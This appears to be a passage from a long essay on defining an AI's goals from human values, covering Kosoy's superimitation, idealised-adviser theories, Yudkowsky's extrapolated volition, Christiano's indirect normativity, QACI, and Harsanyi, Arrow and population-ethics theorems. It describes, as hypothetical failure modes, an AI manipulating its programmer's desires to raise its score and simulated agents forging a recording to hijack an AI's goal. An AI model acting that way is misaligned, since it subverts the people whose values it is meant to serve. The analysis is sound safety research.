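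The AI begins with many hypotheses about the physical universe. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, give a mathematical method for determining which computations the universe runs under each hypothesis. The AI searches those computations for agents and then for its user among them. Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room where the user can read everything on its screen and a camera shows it much of what the user does. At that moment, no other agent affects the AI and is affected by it so directly. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no such user or more than one. Under each remaining hypothesis it infers the user's utility function, and it then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across those hypotheses. It learns only from the user as they were before it could influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

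Kosoy needs a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and finds one in a measure of how *agentic* a policy is. Leaving aside the agent's beliefs, the idea is to give each possible utility function *U* a score:

score(*U*) = *K*(π′) − *K*(*U*),

where π′ is the simplest policy that achieves *U* at least as well as the agent's policy π does. A high score means that the agent does something difficult in pursuit of a goal that is easy to state. The utility functions with the highest scores are the candidates for what the agent wants.

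Suppose the shortest program for a strong chess player takes 50,000 bits, no shorter program plays as well, and the goal "win" takes 1,000 bits. That goal scores 50,000 − 1,000 = 49,000. The contrived goal "make exactly these moves" takes about 50,000 bits to state, so it scores about 0. If the goal is "lose", a 100-bit program that plays the first legal move might do at least as well, giving a score of 100 − 1,000 = −900. A goal that rates all outcomes equally scores about 0 at best, because every policy achieves it. The sensible reading from Rosa's table therefore scores higher than the rational, anti-rational and indifferent ones.

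Kosoy presents this as an argument that behaviour can reveal a utility function after all. It is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it treats success at something difficult as evidence of wanting it. The score works poorly for goals that a person pursues badly. A man who wants to give up smoking but smokes every day is no better at giving up than a simple program that always smokes, so his wish is hard to detect from the score.

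The plan might help him in two ways. Kosoy includes more than outward behaviour in a policy, and expects a mature version to include some of a person's inner mental life, so his thoughts about giving up could count. She also points out that people usually change their behaviour when they learn that it is irrational, so she attributes irrationality to limited computing power, limited information or noise, and not to people's values. A policy covers every situation, including those in which he learns something new, so it may contain evidence of his values that his present behaviour does not.

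Kosoy answers critics who say that humans don't have utility functions by pointing out that the sun doesn't have an exact centre of mass either. Nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers still use its centre of mass successfully. Asking whether an AI is good for people already assumes that they have fairly definite values. This is a fair defence of using utility functions as an approximation, but astronomers can check that the fuzziness at the sun's edge makes little difference to their results, and nobody has yet made a similar check for human values.

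The mathematics is also unfinished. Kosoy conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour would determine its utility function almost uniquely. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked whether one could alter the function slightly in places far from anything the agent does. In Go, for example, making a terrible position a little worse should not change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, since one can change the utilities that follow an action the agent never takes, but she thought other versions might be true. Another commenter noted that a short program can search very thoroughly for good plans if it runs for long enough, so some extremely capable agents might score low on the simple measure. Kosoy said this measure was only a toy model, and that a realistic one would account for running time.

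The measure should identify an agent's utility function exactly only when the agent is perfect, and a perfect agent cannot be improved on. When the agent is an imperfect person, errors in the inferred goal could cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy proposes giving the AI more computing power than the person, but the theory would have to show that the benefit of this extra power exceeds the loss from the errors.

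Kosoy has since renamed the plan computational superimitation. In 2023 she described it as informal and outlined how to develop it through toy models into a realistic design. Her more recent papers lay foundations in learning theory, such as methods for learners that may give several answers at once. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal for money to fund a third researcher, she calls superimitation "one candidate approach". The appeal raised nothing; her group then consisted of her and Alex Appel and had spent about $400,000 in a year.

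Ku's and Kosoy's methods could assign Fred different values from the same brain scan. They would probably agree about the diamond. Kosoy's AI would start from Fred's beliefs, find that the diamond was in box B, and give him that box. Steve's case is less clear. Ku's program looks for Fred's wish to stop hating and gives extra weight to futures in which he acts on it. Kosoy's protocol looks for a single utility function that explains what Fred does and thinks, and gives no special status to wishes about wishes. If hatred explains most of Fred's plans, and his wish to be rid of it explains only an occasional bad night, the highest-scoring function may favour Steve's death.

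## How can what people would want on reflection be defined?

Kosoy's AI consults Fred as he is now, while Ku's program consults the people he might become. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1950s about which version of a person should have final authority.

### Ideal advisers

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all vividly. The observer is consistent, has no personal stake in the matter and no passions that favour one side, but is otherwise a normal human being.

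Richard Brandt applied a similar idea to a single person's desires in 1979. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts. A woman who has disliked dogs since one bit her when she was four might lose the dislike if she often reminded herself how gentle most dogs are. Brandt was willing to call even an odd desire rational if it survived this treatment.

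Peter Railton turned the observer into an adviser. In his 1986 example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want *for* the real one, because their needs differ. For example, the real Lonnie may badly need a doctor's advice that the informed one has no use for.

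In 1989, David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. On his theory, something is good if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. If Fred desires Steve's death but wishes he didn't want it, then by Lewis's definition he doesn't value it, even before imagining it fully.

All of these theories need somebody who can take in a great deal of information and compare what it reveals. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no one person could take in all of it. Part of what it is like to live in a traditional Amish community is never having lived any other way, and an adviser who remembers ten years as a stockbroker can't have that experience. She could forget those years before living in the community and recover all her memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that she could then judge between the lives.

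Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the same facts affect people differently depending on their personalities. A timid adviser and a bold one may both know everything about mountaineering and still disagree about whether climbing is worth the danger. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life would have to be very unlike the person she advises, so it is unclear why that person should listen to her.

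### A question that stays the same

Yudkowsky's theory resembles these. The article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* on Arbital, an online reference work that covered AI alignment, lists Railton's among the academic theories closest to his. But when the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that "I should do X" meant, for Yudkowsky, "I would attempt X if I were fully informed", Yudkowsky rejected the summary and explained why in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008).

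Yudkowsky began with an AI whose goal is "do what I want". Its utility function counts the units of whatever the programmer desires, and counts them double if the desire is strong. The AI can therefore raise its score by making the programmer long for something easy to produce, such as iron atoms, much as Muehlhauser and Helm's machine rewires people to satisfy their desires. Yudkowsky thought no patch would help. For example, if the programmer forbids the AI to modify him, it can't even talk to him, because conversation changes people too.

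Yudkowsky compared two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first is designed to find the sum of 2 and 3. The second is designed to find what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. The AI in the example resembles the second calculator, and Yudkowsky thinks people resemble the first. In his view, they are asking a particular question, which begins roughly "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and continues with perhaps a thousand other things. They can't write the whole question down, but it doesn't change when their desires do.

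Arbital illustrates this with a pill that would make you think it right to murder children. Taking the pill would not make murder right, so you can't call the pill harmless on the grounds that it would. Let *s*₀ be your current state of mind and *E* the process of extrapolation. What you now mean by "right" is *E*(*s*₀). The pill would put you in another state, *s*₁, and murder might be right under *E*(*s*₁), but *E*(*s*₁) is not what you now mean by "right". Similarly, if there were six apples on a table, a pill that made you see seven would not add an apple.

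This is a good reason to have the AI extrapolate from people as they were before it could influence them, as Kosoy's protocol also does. The result then depends heavily on *E*. Ord asked where each person's question comes from, and whether someone whose preferences change later has made a mistake or begun to mean something else by "should". According to Arbital, the question is fixed for each person at each moment. If ancient Greeks who admired a glorious death in battle had built the AI, it could reach a better view only through *E*.

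In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says that the question already includes the arguments that would sway him if he heard them. His present values then approximate the values he would have after hearing them all, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". That qualification matters because the values a person ends up with may depend on the order in which they hear the arguments.

### Two arguments in two orders

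One can write reflection as repeated updating. If *v*ₜ stands for a person's values at step *t* and *e*ₜ for the argument or experience she meets there, then

*v*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*v*ₜ, *e*ₜ),

where *F* is her way of responding. Her values have reached a *fixed point* *v*\* when nothing on the list *L* of permitted arguments would change them:

*F*(*v*\*, *e*) = *v*\* for every *e* in *L*.

Reflective equilibrium is a fixed point of this kind. The method of reaching it goes back to Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a particular case, the person gives up whichever she is less sure of. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a man called Giovanni who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and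 that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs are inconsistent, and Giovanni would drop the third. Somebody else might drop the second and start giving money away. Both would then be consistent, so we can't use consistency to judge which of them reasoned well.

One person can also reach either of two fixed points. Suppose Nadia thinks a hen's pain matters half as much as the same pain in a human, so the weight *w* she gives it is 0.5. According to the *equality argument*, pain is equally bad whoever feels it, so *w* should be 1. According to the *agreement argument*, only beings who can make and keep agreements have moral claims, so *w* should be 0. Nadia responds to arguments as many people do. If an argument's value for *w* is more than 0.6 away from her current one, she finds the conclusion absurd and decides that one of the premises must be false.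 Otherwise she moves halfway towards that value.

| Stage | Equality argument first | Agreement argument first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first argument | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After the second argument | 0.75 (rejects it) | 0.25 (rejects it) |
| After hearing both again | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| In the long run | 1 | 0 |

The two end points are the only fixed points. In each column Nadia hears the same two arguments as often as she likes, so the difference between the end points doesn't come from ignorance. She also makes no obvious mistake, because judging an argument partly by its conclusion is how reflective equilibrium works.

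If Nadia were more open-minded and always moved halfway towards an argument's conclusion, whatever it was, her starting view would gradually stop mattering, but she would never settle on an answer. After many rounds, she would be close to 2/3 whenever she had just heard the equality argument and close to 1/3 whenever she had just heard the other one.

Averaging over many simulated futures, as in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, gives a single answer. But if the first Nadia's two futures have equal weight, the average is 0.5, which is the view she held before hearing either argument and would abandon after hearing one.

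A reader raised this problem with Yudkowsky in 2008, pointing out that somebody's mood on hearing an argument might decide whether they came to trust it. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI should act where the extrapolation is coherent and otherwise leave things alone, which fits the measure of "spread" in the CEV document. This caution is sensible when every available action is risky. But in Nadia's case the AI would do nothing about hens, and if farmers keep hens in painful conditions, doing nothing suits the Nadia who ends at 0 much better than the one who ends at 1.

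### Who chooses the idealisation?

Real people don't follow a rule as simple as Nadia's, and their reflections might converge. Carlsmith accepts that they might, but he doubts that convergence would settle everything. He is a philosopher who had been inclined to define value by idealisation, a view he calls *idealising subjectivism*. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, they would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealisation procedure. The "because" means that the procedure makes its results correct, so nobody can choose a procedure by checking which one gets the right results.

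Some errors are easy to correct. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Telling him so helps him with what he already cares about. Carlsmith thinks the view gets much of its appeal from cases like this, although most idealisation resolves conflicts between a person's values or rejects a desire because of where it came from.

Carlsmith considers three places to look for a standard, the first of which is the world. We could give a person all the facts, without asking what he thinks of the procedure. Carlsmith imagines the result as "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain its appeal, except by analogy with abstract jazz, and he says it would be a terrible mistake to create a field of happy puppies instead. He may see something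 precious that Carlsmith can't, or he may have become an alien with no more claim on Carlsmith than a paperclip-maximising machine. The facts don't determine which description is right, and Rosati's objection applies fully.

The facts also don't determine which influences should be on the list *L*. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealisation includes the novel, her ideal self is selfish. Leaving it out requires someone to decide that the novel brainwashes its readers rather than giving them insight. Arbital's version has the same difficulty, since its list is meant to include valid arguments but not spinning patterns of pixels that hack the brain. It proposes to separate them by conditions the person would endorse.

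That brings in the second possible standard, the person's present attitudes to reflection. But these attitudes may conflict or be mistaken. If a procedure Nadia trusts implied that she should stop caring about her friends, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed. It also isn't obvious why Fred's wish to be rid of his hatred should outrank the hatred, when both are only desires.

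The third is what the person would think of the procedure after going through it. This is circular as a definition and too easy to pass as a test, since a procedure that brainwashed someone into maximising paperclips could also make them grateful for the brainwashing. Nadia at 1 would probably say that hearing the equality argument first had saved her from a prejudice, and Nadia at 0 would say the same about the agreement argument.

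Carlsmith concludes that a person's possible selves are candidate advisers, and that somebody has to choose how much authority to give each one. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every procedure led to that self.

This may be liberating for a person, but it is awkward for a programmer, who has to choose one procedure before the AI starts. The programmer can specify that procedure exactly and still have no justification for it beyond their own values. How much that matters depends on how far the candidates disagree. Carlsmith notes that hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to maximise helium or spend their lives eating bricks, so an AI that followed almost any of them would avoid those results. Christiano,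 the AI safety researcher whose design worried Ku, replied to the essay that idealisation still works as a heuristic if it proceeds by "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The first steps might only remove dangers such as extinction. He granted that even simple steps involve value judgements, and Carlsmith thought this version of idealisation was reasonable.

### Asking a simulated person

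Christiano had published a design in which somebody else takes those steps. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the general idea in one line. The utility of a world *w* is how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to turn that kind of sentence into mathematics. The design works roughly as follows:

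1. A volunteer, here called Ann, produces a long recording, such as a record of everything she types over many days.
2. The definition considers every computer program that would output this recording, and gives more weight to shorter programs. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long has a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ(*p*)).
3. It treats these programs as models of Ann, and uses them to define what she would type next if she found herself in an imaginary setting with an unlimited computer and as much time as she wanted.
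4. In that setting Ann deliberates. She can study, run copies of herself, or build a whole society of careful thinkers to advise her.
5. When she has finished, she specifies a goal, and that is the AI's goal.

These steps define the goal the way a formula defines a number, so no one has to carry them out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state but infeasible to count. The hope is that the AI could estimate Ann's answer without simulating her, as people can often guess what a friend would decide after thinking something over.

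Mathematicians can estimate that number of primes very accurately because the prime number theorem implies that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime. No similar theorem describes what a person would decide after a thousand years of thought. If the AI could find no shortcut, it might use enormous resources on the calculation, as some readers of Christiano's proposal feared.

Christiano's design contains almost no ethics. Ann can work out what idealisation is, which arguments to avoid and even how the AI should make decisions, and this last answer would supply Porter's missing reflective decision theory. But the AI needs some method of reasoning under uncertainty before it can estimate what she would say, so she can't supply that method herself. The design also has no special protection against path dependence. Whatever Ann concludes becomes the goal, so Christiano has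 in effect chosen one of Carlsmith's candidate advisers and given her complete authority.

Christiano thought the design was inadequate and said nobody would want to run an AI with the values it defined. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not *obviously* lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He argued that people facing a catastrophe should concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. Because the proposal was precise, critics could object to a particular step, and they soon did.

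### Programs that imitate Ann

The second step is the weak point, and Christiano (2011) had already warned about it in *Hazards for formal specifications*. The shortest program that outputs a recording of a person may not be a model of that person. If the laws of physics are simple, a program that runs the whole universe and then picks out the place where the recording appears may be shorter than any direct description of her brain. Other agents with far greater resources than hers may also be running a simulation in which the same recording appears.

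Suppose the shortest program that actually models Ann takes *N* bits. Another program describes a simple universe in which intelligent beings have evolved and worked out that someone might use short programs to define an AI's goal. They therefore reproduce Ann's recording perfectly, and when it ends they type a goal that suits themselves. If this program takes *N* − 20 bits, it has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight of the one that models Ann. The definition would then give these beings control of the AI, although they exist only as a mathematical possibility.

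A longer recording wouldn't necessarily expose intelligent impostors, because they could copy that too. An unintelligent impostor would need extra bits to specify when to stop copying and start cheating, but intelligent ones could work out the right moment themselves.

It is hard to say how likely this is, since nobody can list the short programs and check which of them contain schemers. Kosoy suggests in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that one might design an "atheist prior", a way of weighting hypotheses that excludes those in which someone is simulating the AI, but she adds that this might be very difficult in practice. A commenter on *An argument against indirect normativity* pointed out that a related threat isn't peculiar to Christiano's approach, because distant agents might blackmail any AI that uses certain decision theories, whatever its goal. That is a fair defence of the general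 approach, but the definition might still select the wrong person.

### Finding a file instead of a brain

Tamsin Leake's design, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), has a more elaborate defence. Leake developed it at Orthogonal, a research group. Orthogonal plans to write a formal goal that leads to a good world when an AI pursues it, and then design an AI that accepts a formal goal as its input. QACI is Orthogonal's best candidate for the goal.

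The idea is to avoid modelling a brain separately from its surroundings. Suppose Ann opens a file on her laptop on Monday and saves an answer on Friday. The Monday file could contain anything, even random data, because its purpose is to mark a place in the world. The goal depends on what Ann *would have* saved on Friday if the Monday file had contained a certain question. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, define this as follows:

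1. Take all the universes that a universal quantum computer could run, with more weight on simpler ones.
2. In each universe, look for the Monday file using pairs of programs. One program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts them back together. Short, fast pairs count for more.
3. Replace the file with a question of exactly the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions" followed by zeros.
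4. Let the altered world run, and look in its future for an answer file that carries a special signature.
5. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score.
6. Combine the scores from all the universes and places where the search succeeded. The AI tries to choose the action with the highest combined score.

Ann doesn't have to solve ethics in one week, because her answer can put a new question through the same procedure. She might write down what she has worked out so far and pass it to another counterfactual Ann, who has a fresh week to continue. A chain of such weeks could add up to centuries, though each Ann would work for only one week.

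The search in the second step will usually fail. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges that the splitting programs return garbage in the great majority of worlds, and expresses the hope that the successes will outweigh the noise. An accidental match is extremely unlikely, since a one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits and a random string of that length matches it with probability 2^(−8,000,000). Forgery is more worrying, because beings who simulate Ann's world can copy her file exactly.

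Leake and Persson add several safeguards. Two further collections of data, which might include the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia, help to identify the right world. One dates from before the Monday file and the other from after it, and the definition checks that the later one lies in the file's future. Among the worlds where the programs work, the definition gives priority to those closest in time, which makes it harder for a distant civilisation to plant its own copy. The signature comes from a calculation that is meant to need more computing power than the AI or the search programs have, so that neither can forge a signed answer.

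These guards make forgery harder, but nobody has shown that they make it hard enough. Leake and Persson mention "hijacked" simulations as a remaining concern. They wonder whether a different kind of output would lead the AI to ignore worlds where this happens, but are unsure how to arrange it or whether it would help.

Carlsmith's question would remain open even if the search always found the right file. Orthogonal accepts that QACI gives power to whoever answers the question, and that the AI would maximise diamonds if that was what this person wanted. The answer may also depend on what the person reads that week. If Ann reads the equality argument on Tuesday in one chain and the agreement argument in another, the two chains may end with answers as different as the two Nadias'.

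### Porter's objection

Porter thought the approach was an evasion. In 2012 he summarised it as a single line of imaginary code, in which one function models a researcher and another has the model solve the problem of Friendly AI. Such a line is easy to write, but implementing either function is an unsolved problem. He compared the plan to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon where people would work on global warming.

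He had two complaints. The first was that he expected non-human AI to exist before anyone could simulate a human brain, so the simulated researchers would arrive too late. The second was that the design leaves out his own programme, since Christiano's definition contains no account of how to extrapolate values, only a person whom we expect to produce one.

The first complaint is weaker than it looks because, as one of Porter's critics replied, the AI only has to make good guesses about how the simulation would turn out, not run it. People can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow, so it would be strange if a powerful AI could not. The AI could also start with rough guesses on modest hardware and improve them as it became more capable.

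The second complaint is correct, but the critic didn't regard it as an objection. He said he would like to hear about any workable approach Porter found to the original problem. Until then, specifying who should do the thinking was the only part anyone knew how to attack. Postponing a problem can also be progress if it passes to people in a better position to solve it. Ann has no deadline, no rivals and an unlimited computer, whereas Porter's researchers have a generation at most.

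The reply doesn't show that Ann would succeed. If Carlsmith is right, unlimited time to think would help Ann discover where each way of reflecting leads, but she would still have to decide which to follow. Porter's plan has the same problem, since the brain's own standards may conflict. The main difference is that Ann makes the decision in Christiano's design, whereas Porter's relies on a theory of the brain that nobody has yet written to make it.

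### Testing the result on real people

A definition of idealised values could still go wrong in unforeseen ways. A participant in a LessWrong discussion proposed an experiment to catch such errors. Researchers would extract the values of a group of volunteers and secretly predict what an AI with those values would do in serious moral situations. They would then put the same situations to the volunteers. The method would pass if the volunteers made the predicted decisions or endorsed the predictions when shown them.

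A sceptic in the same discussion imagined that some volunteers would be delighted, some would have expected more of whatever they hold sacred but feel unable to argue with a computer, some would want a detail changed, and some would be horrified. These reactions would make it hard to tell whether the method had passed, because idealised values are supposed to differ from present ones, so even a correct method would cause some horror.

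The researchers must then decide whether to trust the method or the volunteers' reactions more. If they trust the method more, the test was unnecessary, because a refusal gives them no reason to stop. If they trust the reactions more, the AI can do only what people already accept, and a panel of eighteenth-century slave owners might have rejected an AI that proposed abolition.

The proposer answered that researchers can check how the program works and repeat the extraction on other samples. He also argued that people might welcome proposals they would never have made, because many good ideas, such as marrying for love, are hard to think of but easy to recognise. He wanted a demanding standard for agreement, like the one for consent to sex, under which reluctant agreement counts as refusal. This would protect volunteers who are afraid to argue with a computer, but it would also give slave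 owners a veto.

Christiano's small steps suggest a better experiment than asking a volunteer to approve the end of a long extrapolation. Researchers could predict what she will think after six months of reading and discussion, and then let her spend the six months. If she reaches different views, the method is wrong, and they needn't decide whether to trust it over her, because she has done the reflecting herself. But this only tests short steps. If a method predicts each six-month step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and one error is enough to make the final result wrong, the probability that it gets 50 steps right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Researchers could correct it after every step, but then the extrapolation would take 25 years, as long as the real reflection it was meant to replace.

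Accuracy also wouldn't determine which path to use. A good method would predict that Nadia moves to 0.75 if she hears the equality argument first and to 0.25 if she hears the agreement argument first. Even if the experiment confirmed both predictions exactly, the researchers would still have to decide which argument to give her first.

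## How would many people's values be combined?

Settling which argument Nadia hears first would give an AI only one person's values. Ku's program uses a social welfare function to combine the preferences of about eight billion people. Infinitely many such functions exist, but a theorem from economics seems to rule out all of them except addition.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi proved the theorem in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain a version that, applied to an AI, has three assumptions:

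- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The AI's preferences satisfy them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, the AI ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, the AI ranks it higher.

The AI must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with every weight above zero:

*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*).

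To see why, take two people, Ines and Omar, and score what each of them gets from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). Suppose the AI could give Ines something worth 0.6 to her and Omar something worth 0.3 to him. Compare two coin tosses:

- *Together*: on heads both get these things, and on tails both get their worst.
- *Apart*: on heads only Ines gets hers, and on tails only Omar gets his.

Ines has an even chance of her 0.6 in both tosses, and Omar has an even chance of his 0.3. Neither cares which coin the AI tosses, so the AI must be indifferent as well. Write *W*(*a*, *b*) for the AI's score when Ines gets *a* and Omar gets *b*, and set *W*(0, 0) to 0. Since the AI goes by expected utility,

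½*W*(0.6, 0.3) + ½*W*(0, 0) = ½*W*(0.6, 0) + ½*W*(0, 0.3),

which gives *W*(0.6, 0.3) = *W*(0.6, 0) + *W*(0, 0.3). When only Ines's share varies, the AI has to rank lotteries exactly as she does, so *W*(0.6, 0) must be 0.6 times some fixed weight. The same goes for Omar, and the total is 0.6*w*₁ + 0.3*w*₂. The argument needs one more assumption, that any outcome for Ines can occur alongside any outcome for Omar.

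*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, argues that a Friendly AI that does anything other than add people's utilities may choose an option that everyone thinks is worse. For example, an AI that values equality might subtract the gap between Ines's and Omar's utilities from their total. It can give them 0.4 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The AI scores the equal split at 0.8 and either result of the toss at 1 − 1 = 0, so it chooses the equal split. According to the post, people value equality because they dislike risk, and their utility functions already include that dislike.

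An egalitarian can reject this. Everyone knows beforehand that the toss will leave someone with nothing, and it seems reasonable to judge the toss by that result rather than by what each person hoped for.

A commenter on the post questioned the assumption about the AI's own preferences. Suppose one agent wants the universe full of paperclips and another wants it full of staples, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war. If the AI must leave neither of them worse off than the war would, it can't choose paperclips or staples outright and has to toss a coin. But under the independence axiom, a mixture of two options can never be better than both. One reply was that an AI should leave some people worse off, such as a kidnapper whose captive it frees. Another was that the designers could toss the coin themselves and then build an AI that satisfies the axioms, which works but looks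 like a trick. The theorem shows that any method other than addition must break at least one of its assumptions, which people who care about fairness may accept.

### The missing scale

Harsanyi's proof doesn't determine the weights. An AI that counted Omar's utility a million times as heavily as Ines's would satisfy every assumption. Giving everyone a weight of 1 doesn't solve this, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary.

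The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem isn't about well-being. Suppose the utility that describes a person's attitude to gambles is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to √5 + √5, or about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has none, the sum is √10, or about 3.16. Adding utilities favours the equal split, although total well-being is the same, so the theorem is compatible with giving priority to the worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Harsanyi needs a further premise here. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend him by assuming that there is a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk. They prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted version of that utilitarian sum. An AI's designers would still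 have to choose the weights.

Brain science might supply a common scale for comparing people's well-being. One could equate pleasure with the firing rate of certain neurons, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the same rate would then have to mean the same well-being in all circumstances. Alternatively, one could count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can detect, but then a more sensitive person would count as gaining more from the same pay rise.

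A different approach is to give everyone an equal say instead of measuring well-being. The simplest way is to stretch each person's scale so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 10. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues instead for giving each person's scores the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The choice of method can change the result. Suppose Ines, Omar and their neighbour Petra want an AI to decide what their village should build.

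| Option | Ines | Omar | Petra | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 17.4 |
| Clinic | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 17.8 |
| School | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |

When everyone's scores have the same range, the bridge wins. Ines's all-or-nothing scores have the largest variance and Petra's evenly spaced ones have the smallest. If the AI instead gives each person's scores a variance of 16, multiplying Ines's by about 0.85, Omar's by 0.89 and Petra's by 0.98, the clinic wins.

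Equal ranges also reward extreme views. *Comparing Utilities* notes that a shrewd voter would give every option either the top or the bottom score. An AI that read people's brains could ignore false reports, but people would have a reason to make their real preferences more extreme. Equal variances reduce this reward but don't remove it. If Omar came to see no value in the clinic, his scores would be 10, 0 and 0, and the village would get the bridge.

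### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the village drops the school. With two options left, each person's favourite counts as one vote under either method of scaling, so the bridge wins two to one. Under equal variances, removing the least popular option has therefore changed the winner from the clinic to the bridge.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that something has to go wrong whenever a rule receives only people's rankings. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two people, and the rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking for society whatever the individual rankings are. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

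- *Unanimity*: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does society.
- *Independence*: society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become society's.

One difficulty in combining people's values is that majority voting can produce a circular ranking. If one person ranks the options bridge, clinic, school, another ranks them clinic, school, bridge, and a third ranks them school, bridge, clinic, then majorities prefer the bridge to the clinic, the clinic to the school and the school to the bridge.

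Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* suggests that an AI may escape Arrow's theorem because it need not treat people's preferences as incomparable. The paper adds that an AI may not need to guard against strategic voting, though that requirement belongs to a related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. An AI could drop the assumption that it knows only people's rankings. If it can tell how strongly people feel, it can add those strengths up, provided it can compare them between people. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if each person's utility is measurable but nobody can compare one person's with another's. The village's AI had numbers for everyone but still broke the independence condition, because it built its common scale from the list of options.

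Developers often train language models on data that resemble Arrow's rankings. People see two answers and pick the better one. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer answer X and would gain 1 unit each from it, while the other 40 prefer Y and would gain 5 each. Y offers a total of 200 units and X only 60. But if everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, X wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and a reward model with the usual exponential formula scores X higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The strength of people's preferences would affect the data only if those with weak preferences sometimes picked the answer they liked less.

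### People who may never exist

Harsanyi's sum assumes a fixed list of people. The LessWrong post on his theorem warns that if the list can change, an AI has an incentive to create, destroy or alter people to make the total easier to raise. Fixing the list at everyone alive today prevents this, but a superintelligence's decisions would also affect who lives in the future, and it would need some way to compare populations of different sizes.

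The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations satisfies all of a few modest conditions. Eckersley presents one with four:

- *Quality*: there is some population of equally and extremely happy people that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- *Dominance addition*: making everyone better off and adding new people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
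- *Inequality aversion*: take any group of well-off people, and pick a low level of welfare and a slightly higher one. If enough people at the low level join the group, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the slightly higher level.
- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is the better one.

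To see the conflict, let 100 be extremely happy and let anything from 1 to 3 be barely worth living.

| Population | Number of people and their welfare |
|---|---|
| Happy few | 1 million at 100 |
| Mixed | 1 million at 101 and 1 billion at 1 |
| Equal crowd | 1,001 million at 2 |
| Better crowd | 1,001 million at 3 |

Dominance addition implies that Mixed is at least as good as the Happy few. Inequality aversion implies that the Equal crowd is at least as good as Mixed, assuming that a billion newcomers are enough. If they aren't, the condition guarantees that some larger number is. Egalitarian dominance implies that the Better crowd is better than the Equal crowd. The Better crowd is therefore better than the Happy few, which contradicts the quality condition.

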